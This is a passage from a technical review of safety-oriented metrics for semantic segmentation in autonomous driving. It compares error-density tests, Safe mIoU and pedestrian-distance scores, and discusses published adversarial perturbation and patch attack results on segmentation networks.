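$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \Delta} \rho_{\max}(\delta) < \alpha$$

The unchanged image is within every budget, so an image that fails without a perturbation also fails this rule.

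Natural perturbations need a different rule, because fog and darkness have no budget to search. Taking the worst result over a set of foggy images would not work well either, since it can only get worse as the set grows, and a tester who collected more images would be more likely to reject the same network. A failure rate avoids this. For N images altered by natural perturbations,

$$F = \frac{\text{number of images with } \rho_{\max} \ge \alpha}{N}$$

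and the network passes if F is no higher than a tolerated rate ε. The value of ε is a decision about acceptable risk, and the images have to represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. A thousand images of light mist say little about dense fog.

### Total errors and new errors

The rules above use all the errors present under the perturbation. The robustness measure prm counts only correct pixels that turn wrong. For a single window, the two are related by

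$$|E(\delta) \cap W| = |E(0) \cap W| + \text{new errors} - \text{repaired errors}$$

A repaired error is a pixel that counted as wrong before the perturbation and no longer does. The table shows four invented cases for a 20-pixel window with α = 0.5.

| Wrong before | New | Repaired | Wrong after | Result with all errors | Density of new errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40 | 0 | 190 | Passes | 10% |
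| 150 | 60 | 10 | 200 | Fails | 15% |
| 210 | 0 | 0 | 210 | Fails | 0% |
| 10 | 180 | 0 | 190 | Passes | 45% |

The window with 210 errors fails although the perturbation had no effect on it. The window that starts with 10 errors and ends with 190 still passes, although the perturbation made almost half of it wrong. The total is the right figure for deciding whether to accept a system, because a planner receives all the errors, whatever caused them. The number of new errors is more useful for comparing how well two networks resist perturbations, since a high total may come from a network that is poor even without a perturbation.

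Counting total errors requires only the ground truth, but counting new errors also requires the network's output for the unperturbed image. That output is easy to get for an attack or an artificial corruption, but a photograph taken in real fog has no fog-free copy that matches it pixel for pixel.

Neither count reflects a pixel's change from one wrong class to another. If the network already labels a bus as a truck and a perturbation makes it label the bus as road, the error density stays the same while the danger rises sharply. A tester would need class weights to detect the difference.

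### The margin

The number of additional errors at which a window fails is its margin:

$$M(W) = \lceil \alpha k^2 \rceil - |E(0) \cap W|$$

The brackets mean rounding up. When α is 0.5, a 20×20-pixel window fails at 200 errors. If it already contains 150, its margin is 50, the number of errors a perturbation must add to make it fail. The densest window does not always have the smallest margin. A 30×30-pixel window with 360 errors has a density of 40%, compared with 37.5% for the smaller window. But it fails only at 450 errors, so its margin is 90.

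The total number of new errors doesn't reliably predict whether an image fails this test, because the result depends on each window's margin. Fifty new errors can make an image fail if they all land in the window that already has 150, while 10,000 spread over the whole image may not. An attack designed to lower pixel accuracy or mIoU isn't designed to concentrate its errors in one window, so it may miss perturbations that would break the density limit. A fairer attack would target individual windows. On a full-size Cityscapes image, the demonstration's critical region has more than 800,000 positions for a 20-pixel window, so the tester would have to choose some and could sensibly start with those that have the smallest margins.

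A window with a small margin can still be hard to break if the network's correct labels are hard to change. Cheng and colleagues also define a measure of this, the smallest perturbation that changes each pixel's label. To make a window with a margin of 50 fail, a perturbation has to change the labels of at least 50 pixels that do not yet count as errors. If an attacker can change only 30 of those pixels' labels within the budget, even by targeting each one separately, no permitted perturbation can make the window fail.

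This argument needs a proven lower limit on the perturbation for each pixel, which takes a certificate and not just a failed attack.

### What a test of the extension would need

There seems to be no published test of the density limit under perturbation, although a search can easily miss one. Piazzoni and colleagues cite the 2021 metric only in passing, as one of several that take an error's context into account. Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper on three-dimensional detection does not cite it, although all three people who proposed the metric are among the paper's authors.

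*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) is the closest work to the failure-rate rule, but it concerns faulty hardware. Munir corrupted the stored weights of YOLOP, a network that detects objects and segments the drivable area and lane lines, then compared each output with the fault-free one and applied a fixed rule to decide whether it was still usable. For each type of fault, Munir sampled 385 of 204,000 possible configurations, enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

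That precision is enough for comparing types of fault, between which Munir found large differences, but not for accepting a driving system. The margin is narrower when failures are rare, but a measured failure rate of 3% could still mean a true rate of about 5%. If none of 385 independently sampled images fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.8%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a failure.

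Even a failure rate of 0.1% may not be low, since at ten images a second it means one failed image every 100 seconds on average. A single failed image may not matter if the next one is correct, but ten in a row would leave the planner with bad labels for a full second. The failure rate doesn't show whether failures are consecutive, so a tester would also have to record how long they last. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from a five-minute drive are much weaker evidence than 3,000 images from separate scenes.

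## Other safety-weighted scores for segmentation, compared on driving data

The density test accounts for where wrong pixels lie and how closely they cluster, but it treats all confusions between classes alike. Several other groups have tried to make segmentation scores reflect danger by weighting errors according to the classes confused, a pedestrian's distance from the vehicle, or an estimate of each pixel's relevance. Most of the resulting scores are averages, which are useful for ranking networks but much less useful for accepting or rejecting a single output.

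### Training with severities

Segmentation networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the true class. If a pixel shows a car and the network gives "car" a probability of 0.4, the cross-entropy is 0.92 whether the other 0.6 goes to "bus" or to "road".

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, replace it with a Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another when every move between classes has a price. The ground truth puts all the probability on one class, so there is only one way to make the move, and the loss for a pixel is simply

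$$L = \sum_i s_i \, f(d_{i,j^*})$$

Here s_i is the probability the network gives to class i, j* is the true class, d is the severity of confusing the two, and f is an increasing function, such as the square. With invented severities of 1 for labelling a car as a bus and 5 for labelling it as road, the losses are 0.6 and 3.0. Squaring the severities leaves the first loss at 0.6 and raises the second to 15.

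This changes how a network learns, but Liu and colleagues still score the result with IoU. On Cityscapes, SegNet, an early network, reached an IoU of 62.8% for "person" with cross-entropy and 87.5% with squared severities. But for this comparison they let the severity depend only on the true class, so labelling a car as road was penalized as much as labelling it as a bus. An older loss that also weights pixels by their true class had reached 84.1%. The Cityscapes figures therefore give little evidence of whether it helps to make the severity depend on the predicted class as well.

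Liu and colleagues' driving test in the simulator CARLA does use a severity for each pair of classes. They started with severities set by hand and gradually replaced each one with the distance between the network's average features for the two classes. A driving agent used the segmentation network's internal features as its view of the road and learned by trial and error, with penalties for crashes and for leaving the lane. The average distance between collisions with a person rose from 12.61 km to 30.43 km, and in an unfamiliar town from 2.53 km to 7.82 km.

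These gains are large, but it is unclear whether the severities measure danger. A distance between features is the same in both directions, but Liu and colleagues argue that labelling a person as road is much worse than labelling road as a person.

They also ran the segmentation inside a driving system built by another group. The distance per collision was 12.4 km with cross-entropy, 15.7 km with the older loss and 20.7 km with learned severities. The total distances driven were 31.9, 35.2 and 47.5 km, implying between two and three collisions in each case. The average speed rose from 9.3 km/h with cross-entropy to 20.4 km/h with learned severities. Driving farther and faster without more collisions is better driving, but two or three collisions are too few to establish that one network is safer than another.

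### Safe mIoU

*IDD-AW* puts the severity of a confusion into the score itself. The benchmark consists of 5,000 images from India in rain, fog, snow and low light, with 30 classes arranged in a tree of four levels. Truck and bus are close together in this tree, at a distance of 1, while sidewalk and motorcycle are 3 apart. For a class c that the tester has declared important, the safe IoU is

$$\mathrm{IoU}^{\text{safe}}_c = \mathrm{IoU}_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \frac{d(c,s)}{n} \cdot \frac{|G_c \cap P_s|}{|G_c \cup P_c|}$$

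G_c is the set of pixels of class c in the ground truth, P_s is the set of pixels the network labels as s, d is the tree distance and n is the number of levels. For an unimportant class, the sum includes only the important classes that the network confuses it with. By default, every class is important except the sky and far objects. Safe mIoU is the mean over all classes and can be negative.

The benchmark's main network scored 64% on mIoU and 51% on Safe mIoU. On the snow images, the two scores were 53% and 28%. The gap was much larger for some classes, such as "person" in rain (48% and 15%) and "sidewalk" in fog (24% and −48%).

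The formula can only subtract from the IoU, so a drop is not in itself a sign of danger. The penalty for a class cannot exceed 1 − IoU, so the safe IoU always lies between 2 × IoU − 1 and the IoU. For "sidewalk" in fog, the possible range was −52% to 24%. The result of −48% is close to the bottom, which means that nearly all the errors were sidewalk pixels that the network assigned to distant classes. For "person" in rain, the range was −4% to 48%, and the result of 15% is near the middle. The position in the range is more informative than the size of the drop, because a class with a high IoU can only have a small drop.

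The same limits tie Safe mIoU closely to mIoU when networks are good. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest for the best Safe mIoU on these images. The winner had an mIoU of 68.32% and a Safe mIoU of 64.73%. The entry with the highest mIoU, 68.54%, came second with a Safe mIoU of 63.52%. Across the six teams and two baseline networks in the paper's table, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.93, which suggests that they are closely related, although the paper concludes that they are not directly correlated. The two rankings differ only in three swaps between neighbours, each between networks less than 0.3 points apart on mIoU.

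It is also unclear what the competition's columns contain. For the same baseline, the competition lists a Safe mIoU of 60.56%, and 51.32% when only traffic participants count as important. The original paper gives the reverse, 51% and 60%. The original order makes sense because adding important classes can only lower the score, so the competition may have swapped its columns or averaged over different classes. The winner leads in both columns, so the order of the top two is the same either way.

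A bigger weakness is that tree distance measures how closely classes are related in meaning, which is only a rough guide to danger. *Hier-COS* (2025), a paper on image classification with class trees, argues that average tree distances are hard to compare because they depend on the tree's height, balance and branching. *IDD-AW* gives the distance between person and rider in its own tree as 1 in the text and 2 in a figure caption, so the penalty for confusing them is either a quarter or a half of the maximum.

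Unlike the density test, Safe mIoU reduces the penalty when a network labels a bus as a truck, to a quarter of the maximum. But like mIoU, it ignores whether the wrong pixels are clustered, so trimming a total of 10,000 pixels from the outlines of a hundred pedestrians lowers the score as much as completely missing one 10,000-pixel pedestrian.

### Distance and braking zones

Scoring each pedestrian separately avoids this problem. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, ask how far away a pedestrian can be before the network starts to miss people. For a required IoU of δ, their score is

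$$\mathrm{dIoU}_\delta = \max \{\, d : \mathrm{IoU}(p) \ge \delta \text{ for every pedestrian } p \text{ within distance } d \,\}$$

A segmentation network was tested on 486 simulated daylight images with 1,196 pedestrians. Its IoU fell roughly linearly with distance. Every pedestrian within 54 m had an IoU of at least 0.15, and every one within 33 m had at least 0.5. Neither distance can be worked out from the network's mIoU on these images, which was 53.9%.

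The score is a minimum, so one bad result can determine it. That is appropriate for a safety requirement but makes the score sensitive to faulty data. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier near 52 m to a bounding box that enclosed two people at different distances; the network had not missed anyone. As with any worst result from a test set, a figure of 33 m means little unless the reader knows how many pedestrians it was computed from.

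Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, count missed pedestrians by braking zone. For a car at up to 50 km/h, the zones extend 12.5 m ahead (the emergency braking distance), 25 m (the normal braking distance) and 50 m (twice the normal braking distance). Each zone includes the shorter ones.

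When one patch of predicted labels covers several pedestrians, each of them would get a low ordinary IoU. Brüggemann and colleagues therefore exclude from the union any pixels that the network correctly labelled on other pedestrians. In their example, a patch covering two people equally gives one of them an ordinary IoU of 0.50 and a "fair" IoU of 0.99.

Their 50 synthetic images contained 893 pedestrians, and the network missed 244 of them entirely. Only 15 of these were in the largest zone (50 m), and one was within 12.5 m. The miss rate was 5% inside the 50 m zone and 39% outside it. These figures count a pedestrian as found if a single pixel is right. If a pedestrian needs a fair IoU above 50% to count as found, the number missed in the 50 m zone rises to 125, or 41% of those present. The higher figure probably overstates the danger, because a planner might well brake for a pedestrian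 whose lower half the network missed. The right threshold, like the right α, depends on the planner.

The zones are also placeholders, according to Brüggemann and colleagues, and the distances used do not include reaction time. A half-second delay at 50 km/h adds 6.9 m, so an emergency stop would take more than 19 m.

Both methods show whether the network found each person, which a density of wrong pixels does not. They require ground truth that separates pedestrians from one another and gives their distances. They cover only real pedestrians, so a missed crate or a pedestrian falsely detected on an empty road does not affect either result. A large enough patch of either error would fail the density test.

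### Relevance pixel by pixel

Breitenstein's weighted IoU keeps all the classes and gives every wrong pixel i its own weight:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_w = \frac{TP}{TP + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} w(i)}$$

With w = 1 everywhere this is the ordinary IoU. The weight combines five quantities:

- how many pedestrians and riders are nearby
- how unsure the network is of its label
- how unusual the predicted class is at that place in the image
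- how soon the vehicle would reach the object at 50 km/h
- the cost of the confusion, based on what injuries cost, with a person labelled as drivable surface at the top

The time to reach an object matters for objects up to about 60 m away, assuming a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 35 m in that time, and normal braking in the Wuppertal zones adds 25 m. By this standard, the network that Lyssenko and colleagues tested fell slightly short even at the looser threshold.

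On the Cityscapes validation images, the weighting made almost no difference: mIoU was 80.23% and weighted mIoU was 80.35%. On a small set of images chosen for their difficulty, it lowered the score from 74.12% to 72.33%. Breitenstein also relabelled part of a person as road in one segmentation, which then had an mIoU of 60.67% and a weighted mIoU of 56.03%.

Breitenstein attributes the gap to the relabelled person, but the comparison doesn't include the image's weighted score before the change. Much of the gap may already have been there, since another image without such a change had an even larger one, with scores of 63.29% and 57.03%.

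Two of the five weights, uncertainty and position, can also make dangerous errors count for less. If a network confidently labels a pedestrian in the middle of the road as road, the error gets a low uncertainty weight. It also gets a low position weight, because road is a normal label there. These weights help find odd images, which was Breitenstein's main aim, but a safety score would be better without them.

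### A pedestrian and a patch of sky

Two errors of about the same size make the differences easier to see. For the camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, an adult 20 m straight ahead covers about 50 by 200 pixels, or 10,000 in all. In one version of the image, the network labels the whole person as road. In a second version, it finds the person but labels 10,000 pixels of sky as building.

Suppose the image contains 900,000 pixels each of road and building, and 100,000 each of person and sky. The other 90,000 person pixels belong to someone much closer, and the network labels them correctly. With these pixel counts, the two errors get the same standard scores. The table lists the other scores for each error.

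| Score | Person labelled as road | Sky labelled as building |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| mIoU | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Average loss with severities, Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Safe mIoU, *IDD-AW* | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Distance without a miss, Lyssenko and colleagues | Just under 20 m | No miss |
| Pedestrians missed within 25 m, Brüggemann and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted mIoU, Breitenstein | 95.9% | 99.4% |
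| Density test, k_safe = 20, α = 0.5 | Fails | Passes |

The result for the loss is based on severities of 10 and 1 and a network that predicts every label with full confidence. For Safe mIoU, the assumption is that person and road are as far apart as the tree allows, which lowers the score for "person" from 90% to 80%. The sky error adds no further penalty because neither sky nor building is an important class. With the uncertainty and position weights set to zero, the five quantities in Breitenstein's score give a weight of about 1.5 for the person and 0.2 for the sky.

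All the safety-weighted scores rank the missed person as the worse error. The density test does so only because the critical region excludes the top of the image. A patch of building mislabeled as sky inside that region would fail the test just as the missed person does.

But averaging over many images soon hides the distinction. If the image is one of 500 with the same mix of classes, and the other 499 are perfect, Safe mIoU is 99.99% with either error. The distance score still drops to just under 20 m, and the density test still rejects the one image. Averages can show that one network makes fewer dangerous errors than another across many scenes, which a single failed image cannot show. A limit on the worst pedestrian or the worst window is much closer to what a tester needs when deciding whether to accept a system. The two limits would work well together, since the density test also covers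 obstacles that are not people.

### The scores in use now

Plain mIoU remains the usual choice. *LiDSeg* (2026), a method for segmenting street scenes in bad weather, reports mIoU and per-class IoU on ACDC. *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception* (2026) uses mIoU for the drivable area and lanes, and calls it a standard metric.

None of the scores above seems to have become common practice. The 2024 competition is the latest published use of Safe mIoU that is easy to find, though there may be others. The ideas behind the scores have remained in use more than the formulas have. *SUV* (2026), which predicts how a road scene will look in the next moments, limits its mIoU to cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians within 50 m of the vehicle. This is a simple way to weight by class and distance, although everything inside the limit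 still counts equally.

Severity weighting is also used outside driving. *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (2025) trains networks with penalties that depend on a class tree, and cites earlier medical work that used Wasserstein losses. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) concerns navigation aids for pedestrians. Its main safety score is the rate at which the network labels road as sidewalk, and it reports the opposite error separately. A driving test could likewise report how often the network labels obstacles as road, without having to justify a class tree or cost matrix.

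Newer safety scores for driving mostly evaluate detected objects instead of pixels. Liao and colleagues take this approach, as does *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), which combines objects and lanes. One likely reason is that a three-dimensional box already has a position in metres, from which a tester can calculate a braking distance, while a pixel label first needs a separate depth measurement.

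## Experiments with adversarial images and printed patches

Attack experiments on segmentation networks usually report pixel accuracy or mIoU, not error density. Some attacks lower these scores so much that the images would fail almost any density test. In milder cases, whether an image passes depends on where the wrong pixels are, which neither score measures.

### Early attacks were too weak

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute whether raising or lowering each colour value in an image would make the labels worse. The simplest attack does this once and changes every value in the harmful direction by the maximum allowed amount. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the directions after each one.

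Arnab and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on Cityscapes images shrunk to 1024 × 512 pixels. Even changes of a quarter of a brightness level caused new errors in every network they tested. With changes of 32 levels, the single-step attack left PSPNet, a widely used network, with 2.5% of its normal IoU. Under the same attack on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs of everyday objects, PSPNet kept 27.9%. They suspected that street scenes vary less and so lead networks to learn more fragile weights, but did not establish this. They also found that transforming the image, such as by rescaling it, gives real protection only against attackers who do not expect it.

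These attacks still made the networks look more robust than they were. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attribute this to the quantity that most attacks maximise, the cross-entropy summed over all pixels, which keeps growing for pixels that are already misclassified. A pixel whose true class has a probability of 1% has roughly 20 times as much influence on the attack's next step as one at 95%, although only the second still needs to be changed. One of their remedies is to drop pixels from the sum once they are misclassified.

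DDC-AT is a method of adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. On Pascal VOC, with a budget of 2/255, two earlier attacks reduced a DDC-AT network's accuracy to 7.1% and 3.9%, while the combined attacks of Croce and colleagues reduced it to 0.2%. Croce and colleagues also trained their own network, which kept an accuracy of 71.7% at 8/255 but only 28.1% at 12/255, so a claim of robustness means little without the budget.

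### Ten attacks on every image

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on each image, including four from Croce's group and two of their own. They tested ordinary networks and 22 adversarially trained ones with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For Cityscapes, they halved the width and height of the images to 1024 × 512 pixels and left void pixels out of the score. The table shows some of their results, with mIoU computed in the usual way over the whole test set.

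| Network | Training images | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | mIoU before | mIoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Ordinary | 93.09% | 0.00% | 66.28% | 0.00% |
| PSPNet | Half attacked (DDC-AT) | 92.80% | 0.01% | 63.90% | 0.01% |
| PSPNet | All attacked (PGD) | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
| DeepLabv3 | All attacked (PGD) | 84.69% | 48.38% | 34.79% | 15.73% |
| PSPNet | All attacked (SegPGD) | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

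PGD is the standard iterative attack, and SegPGD is a version adapted to segmentation. Every network trained on an even mix of ordinary and attacked images collapsed under attack as completely as networks trained only on ordinary images, although earlier papers had reported the mixed-training networks as robust. On Cityscapes, only networks trained entirely on attacked images had any protection.

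That protection reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust network in the table mislabels 16.68% of the pixels in them, 2.4 times as many as the ordinary PSPNet, and its mIoU of 31% is less than half as high. This is too inaccurate for driving even without an attack, so the network's score of 69.84% under attack is mainly of scientific interest.

None of the ten attacks alone reduced the accuracy of the table's DeepLabv3 network to less than 50%, but taking the most damaging result for each image reduced it to 48.38%. Even these figures are only upper limits on the networks' worst-case accuracy.

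### Small objects disappear first

The best evidence on small objects comes from Pascal VOC. Halmosi and colleagues attacked a network from Croce's group and computed its mIoU in two ways. When they pooled each class's pixel counts over all images, the attack lowered mIoU from 72.09% to 32.79%. When they computed mIoU for each image and then averaged, it fell from 74.07% to 13.20%, so the pooled score understates much of the damage. In their example pictures of birds, the attacks remove the small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but leave much of the large one.

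Adversarial training may have taught the network to segment large objects well at the expense of small ones. Networks can also favor the background over objects. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation images. Under attack, a PSPNet trained only on attacked images had an accuracy of 46.15% with the background included, but 9.06% on the objects alone. A driving network with this fault would segment the road and sky correctly but miss people, while its overall accuracy remained respectable.

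It is less clear whether that happens in street scenes. On Cityscapes, the gap between the two ways of averaging is reversed, with the most robust PSPNet scoring 20.29% with pooled counts and 22.67% image by image. This does not show that small objects are safe there, since both figures are low and average over many classes. But the birds are not direct evidence about pedestrians, and a score for each pedestrian, like that of Lyssenko and colleagues, would answer the question better than either average.

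The density test can also fail to detect that a pedestrian is missing from the segmentation if k_safe stays at 20 for half-size images. On the camera that Pinggera and colleagues used, an adult 50 cm wide at 50 m is then only 11.5 pixels wide and fills about 48% of a 20-pixel window after the border tolerance. At α = 0.5, the image would pass even if the segmentation missed the person entirely, so the tester has to halve k_safe too.

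### Newer attacks and defences

Attacks have continued to improve, though earlier ones had already removed most of ordinary networks' accuracy. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that first concentrates on pixels the network labels correctly and with confidence, then moves on to less certain ones. The accuracy of an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes fell from 95.3% to 7.2% at a budget of 0.25/255 and to 0.0% at 1/255. The accuracy of a DDC-AT network fell from 94.9% to 62.9% and 4.1% at the same budgets.

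These figures come from central crops of the images, so they are not exactly comparable with those of Halmosi and colleagues, but they show that an attacker needs far less than a budget of 8/255. However, an ordinary image file stores whole numbers and would round away a change of a quarter of a step, so an attacker would have to alter the values after the software has converted them to decimals.

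TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six attacks compared in the paper that introduced it. However, the older attack that drops misclassified pixels lowered accuracy more in three of the six comparisons on Cityscapes. This supports running several attacks instead of trusting the latest one.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, defend networks by training them with an attack called EroSeg, which starts with the pixels whose labels are least certain and spreads to more stable ones. On Cityscapes, a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabv3 from 60.09% to 1.54%. The same attack reduced the mIoU of their best version of the network from 50.94% to 25.41%.

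The second network looks like a much better compromise than those of Halmosi and colleagues, but it faced a much weaker test. Its mIoU was 33.06% after ten PGD steps and 25.41% after twenty, so it was still falling when the attack stopped. Several of the ten attacks used by Halmosi and colleagues ran for 200 or 300 steps. Song and colleagues also trained DeepLabv3 networks with SegPGD for comparison, and their mIoU was between 16% and 21% under the 20-step attack. Halmosi and colleagues found about 0% for a DeepLabv3 trained with SegPGD on half-attacked batches. The networks and training runs differ, but the contrast is a good reason to wait for results from a stronger attack before relying on the 25% figure.

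Song and colleagues report that pixels near object edges, in complex textures and on small objects change most easily, while large uniform areas are stable, and they base the attack on this observation. At very small budgets, many of the new errors may therefore be thin strips along outlines. A border tolerance or safety buffer partly covers these strips, but not the errors on small objects.

### What accuracy implies about density

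A low enough accuracy guarantees a dense window. This argument is not in any of the papers above, but it needs only arithmetic. When DeepLabv3 has an average accuracy of 48.38%, it mislabels 51.62% of the scored pixels, so at least one image must be that bad or worse. Halmosi and colleagues' images each consist of two squares of 512 by 512 pixels, so more than half of the scored pixels must be wrong in at least one square of that image. The squares divide exactly into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, so the same must be true of at least one tile. That is enough to fail at k_safe = 20 and α = 0.5, before clearing tolerated errors.

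The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images. If each has the same weight in the average, at least 17 must have half or more of their scored pixels wrong, because no image can be more than 100% wrong. The true number is probably much higher, since it would be 17 only if the attack got every scored pixel wrong in those images and just under half wrong in each of the others.

In this argument, error density is calculated over scored pixels only, which leaves out void pixels. If void pixels count as correct, they lower the density, and an image with 51.62% of its scored pixels wrong is certain to fail only if void pixels cover no more than about 3% of it.

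Excusing errors outside the critical region weakens the conclusion much more. Every pixel outside the demonstration's region, 58% of the image, could be wrong without affecting the result. To guarantee that half of the region is wrong, at least 79% of the image has to be wrong, so accuracy has to fall to about 21% or less. DeepLabv3's accuracy of 48.38% is well above that threshold. The ordinary PSPNet's accuracy is 0.00%, so it fails wherever the tester puts the region. The border tolerance cannot prevent this failure, because a window in the middle of the road contains no borders.

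The network's 69.84% accuracy does not determine whether an image would pass. If every pixel is scored, the network mislabels about 158,000 pixels in an average image. If these errors were spread evenly, every window would have an error density of about 30%, and the image would pass. If they formed a solid square, it would be almost 400 pixels wide, enough to cover the road ahead, and the image would fail by a wide margin. The errors could also all lie outside the critical region.

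### Why surviving an attack is not a pass

An attack designed to maximise total error gains little by concentrating its errors in one window, because mislabelling all 400 pixels of a 20×20-pixel window adds less to the total than mislabelling 401 pixels scattered elsewhere.

How testers select results adds to the problem. Suppose one attack makes 35% of the pixels wrong, spread evenly, and another produces a solid block of 162 by 162 wrong pixels on the road, or 5% of the image. A tester who selects the result with the lowest accuracy keeps the first and discards the second, although only the second fails at α = 0.5.

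Croce and colleagues' results show that an attack's effect depends on the metric it targets. At 12/255 on Pascal VOC, an attack on accuracy left their network with an accuracy of 31.5% and an mIoU of 10.3%. An attack on mIoU left 36.9% of pixels correct but lowered the mIoU to 6.7%. The second attack weights each pixel by how rare its class is, so a person's pixels count for more than the road's. This is closer to what matters for safety, but it still adds up errors over the whole image.

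An attack on the density limit would add up the loss over one window only:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \Delta} \; \sum_{p \in W} \mathcal{L}(p, \delta)$$

Here W is the window and 𝓛(p, δ) is the loss at pixel p when the image carries the perturbation δ. The sum would leave out pixels that are already mislabelled, and the attack could stop once 200 of the 400 pixels in the window were mislabelled. It could still alter the whole image, since a network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. Croce and colleagues say segmentation attacks are hard because they must change at least 100,000 labels at once. Changing 200 should be much easier, so a network that keeps 70% of its pixels correct under the usual attacks may well fail in its weakest window.

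The published attacks can therefore prove that a network fails the acceptance rule for perturbed images, but they cannot show that it passes.

### Patches in the middle of the road

A patch attack needs only a printed pattern somewhere in the scene, whereas changing every pixel slightly requires access to the image between the camera and the network. The pattern is plainly visible and may have any colours, so a norm budget does not describe it well. The natural limits are its size and possible locations.

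Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch for each of seven networks. They pasted the patches, each 200 by 200 pixels (1.9% of the image), digitally into the centre of full-size Cityscapes images rather than printing them. To make the patches work in unfamiliar scenes, they trained each one on 2,975 images with random scaling, cropping and mirroring, then tested it on the validation images. The table compares each network's mIoU with a patch of random noise, the patch trained for that network, and the most damaging patch trained for any other network.

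| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst patch from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

The PIDNet scores look too high. These are small networks built for speed, yet PIDNet-L scores above the 86.7% reached by the seven-billion-parameter system. Perhaps its training data included the validation images, or its score was calculated differently. The drops within each row are still informative.

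Shekhar and colleagues give no error densities, but their pictures show where the errors occur. The errors mostly stay close to the patch in the six convolutional networks, which build up their labels from neighbouring pixels. In one picture, PIDNet-L labels a large area in the middle of the road as sidewalk. The errors spread much farther in SegFormer, whose transformer lets distant parts of the image influence one another. In the example, SegFormer labels sky and vegetation at the top and left of the image as building.

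The errors near the patch are almost certainly dense enough to fail the test. A solid block of 15 by 15 wrong pixels is enough at the demonstration's settings, and the area of false sidewalk is visible at a glance even in a small reproduction. This area also lies in the vehicle's path, largely because the patch is at the centre of the image, which is inside the demonstration's critical region. A patch on a building at the side might cause equally dense errors that the test would not count.

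The comparison with SegFormer shows why mIoU can mislead here. Its mIoU falls by 36 points, more than three times as much as PIDNet-L's. But labeling sky as building is unlikely to change what the vehicle does, whereas Shekhar and colleagues point out that a sidewalk or fence predicted in the middle of the road could cause emergency braking or a sharp turn. A few pictures are not enough to rank the two networks by danger, but the density inside the critical region would be easy to measure with the same data.

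A density test with patches also needs a rule for scoring the pixels the patch covers. If the ground truth still labels them "road", the patch alone can produce a solid block of 40,000 wrong pixels, and the image would fail even if the patch were harmless noise. "Road" would also be the wrong label when someone holds a poster in front of a car, because that person is an obstacle. It seems best to exclude the covered pixels and count only the errors around them.

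### Printed patches

A real patch has to be large and work from changing distances and angles. On a camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, an upright poster one metre wide spans at least 200 pixels only when it is within 11.5 m. That is shorter than the 12.5 m emergency braking distance that Brüggemann and colleagues assumed for 50 km/h. From farther away, the attacker has fewer pixels or needs a bigger surface, such as the back of a lorry.

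Driving experiments with physical patches found milder effects than the digital experiments did. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by Nesti and colleagues in the CARLA simulator and in the real world. The patches lowered the networks' accuracy, but the segmentation was hard to corrupt. Rossolini and colleagues, from the same group, continued this work with networks fast enough for driving, and Shekhar and colleagues based their training loss on a simplified version of the one in that work.

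Printed patches can work under easier conditions. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) used simple solid shapes, photographed in ten arrangements from ten viewpoints each. A patch trained in simulation and then printed made the network label a real cylinder as a cube. The label changed beyond the area under the patch to cover the object, so the errors formed a solid cluster. However, a few shapes on a plain background are much simpler than a street scene, and this network already produced noisy labels without an attack.

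*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) tests patches in a setting closer to driving. It disguises them as manhole covers and reports that they cause errors in both segmentation and depth estimation in simulated driving scenes. The disguise is alarming because nobody would remove a manhole cover, and it lies in the vehicle's path. But a cover is also flat on the road, so it takes up little of the camera's image. From a camera 1.2 m above the road with the same focal length, a cover 60 cm across is 69 pixels wide and 4 high at a distance of 20 m. At 10 m it is 138 pixels wide and 17 high, still less than a tenth of the area of the patches in the table.

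### Attacking a network without knowing it

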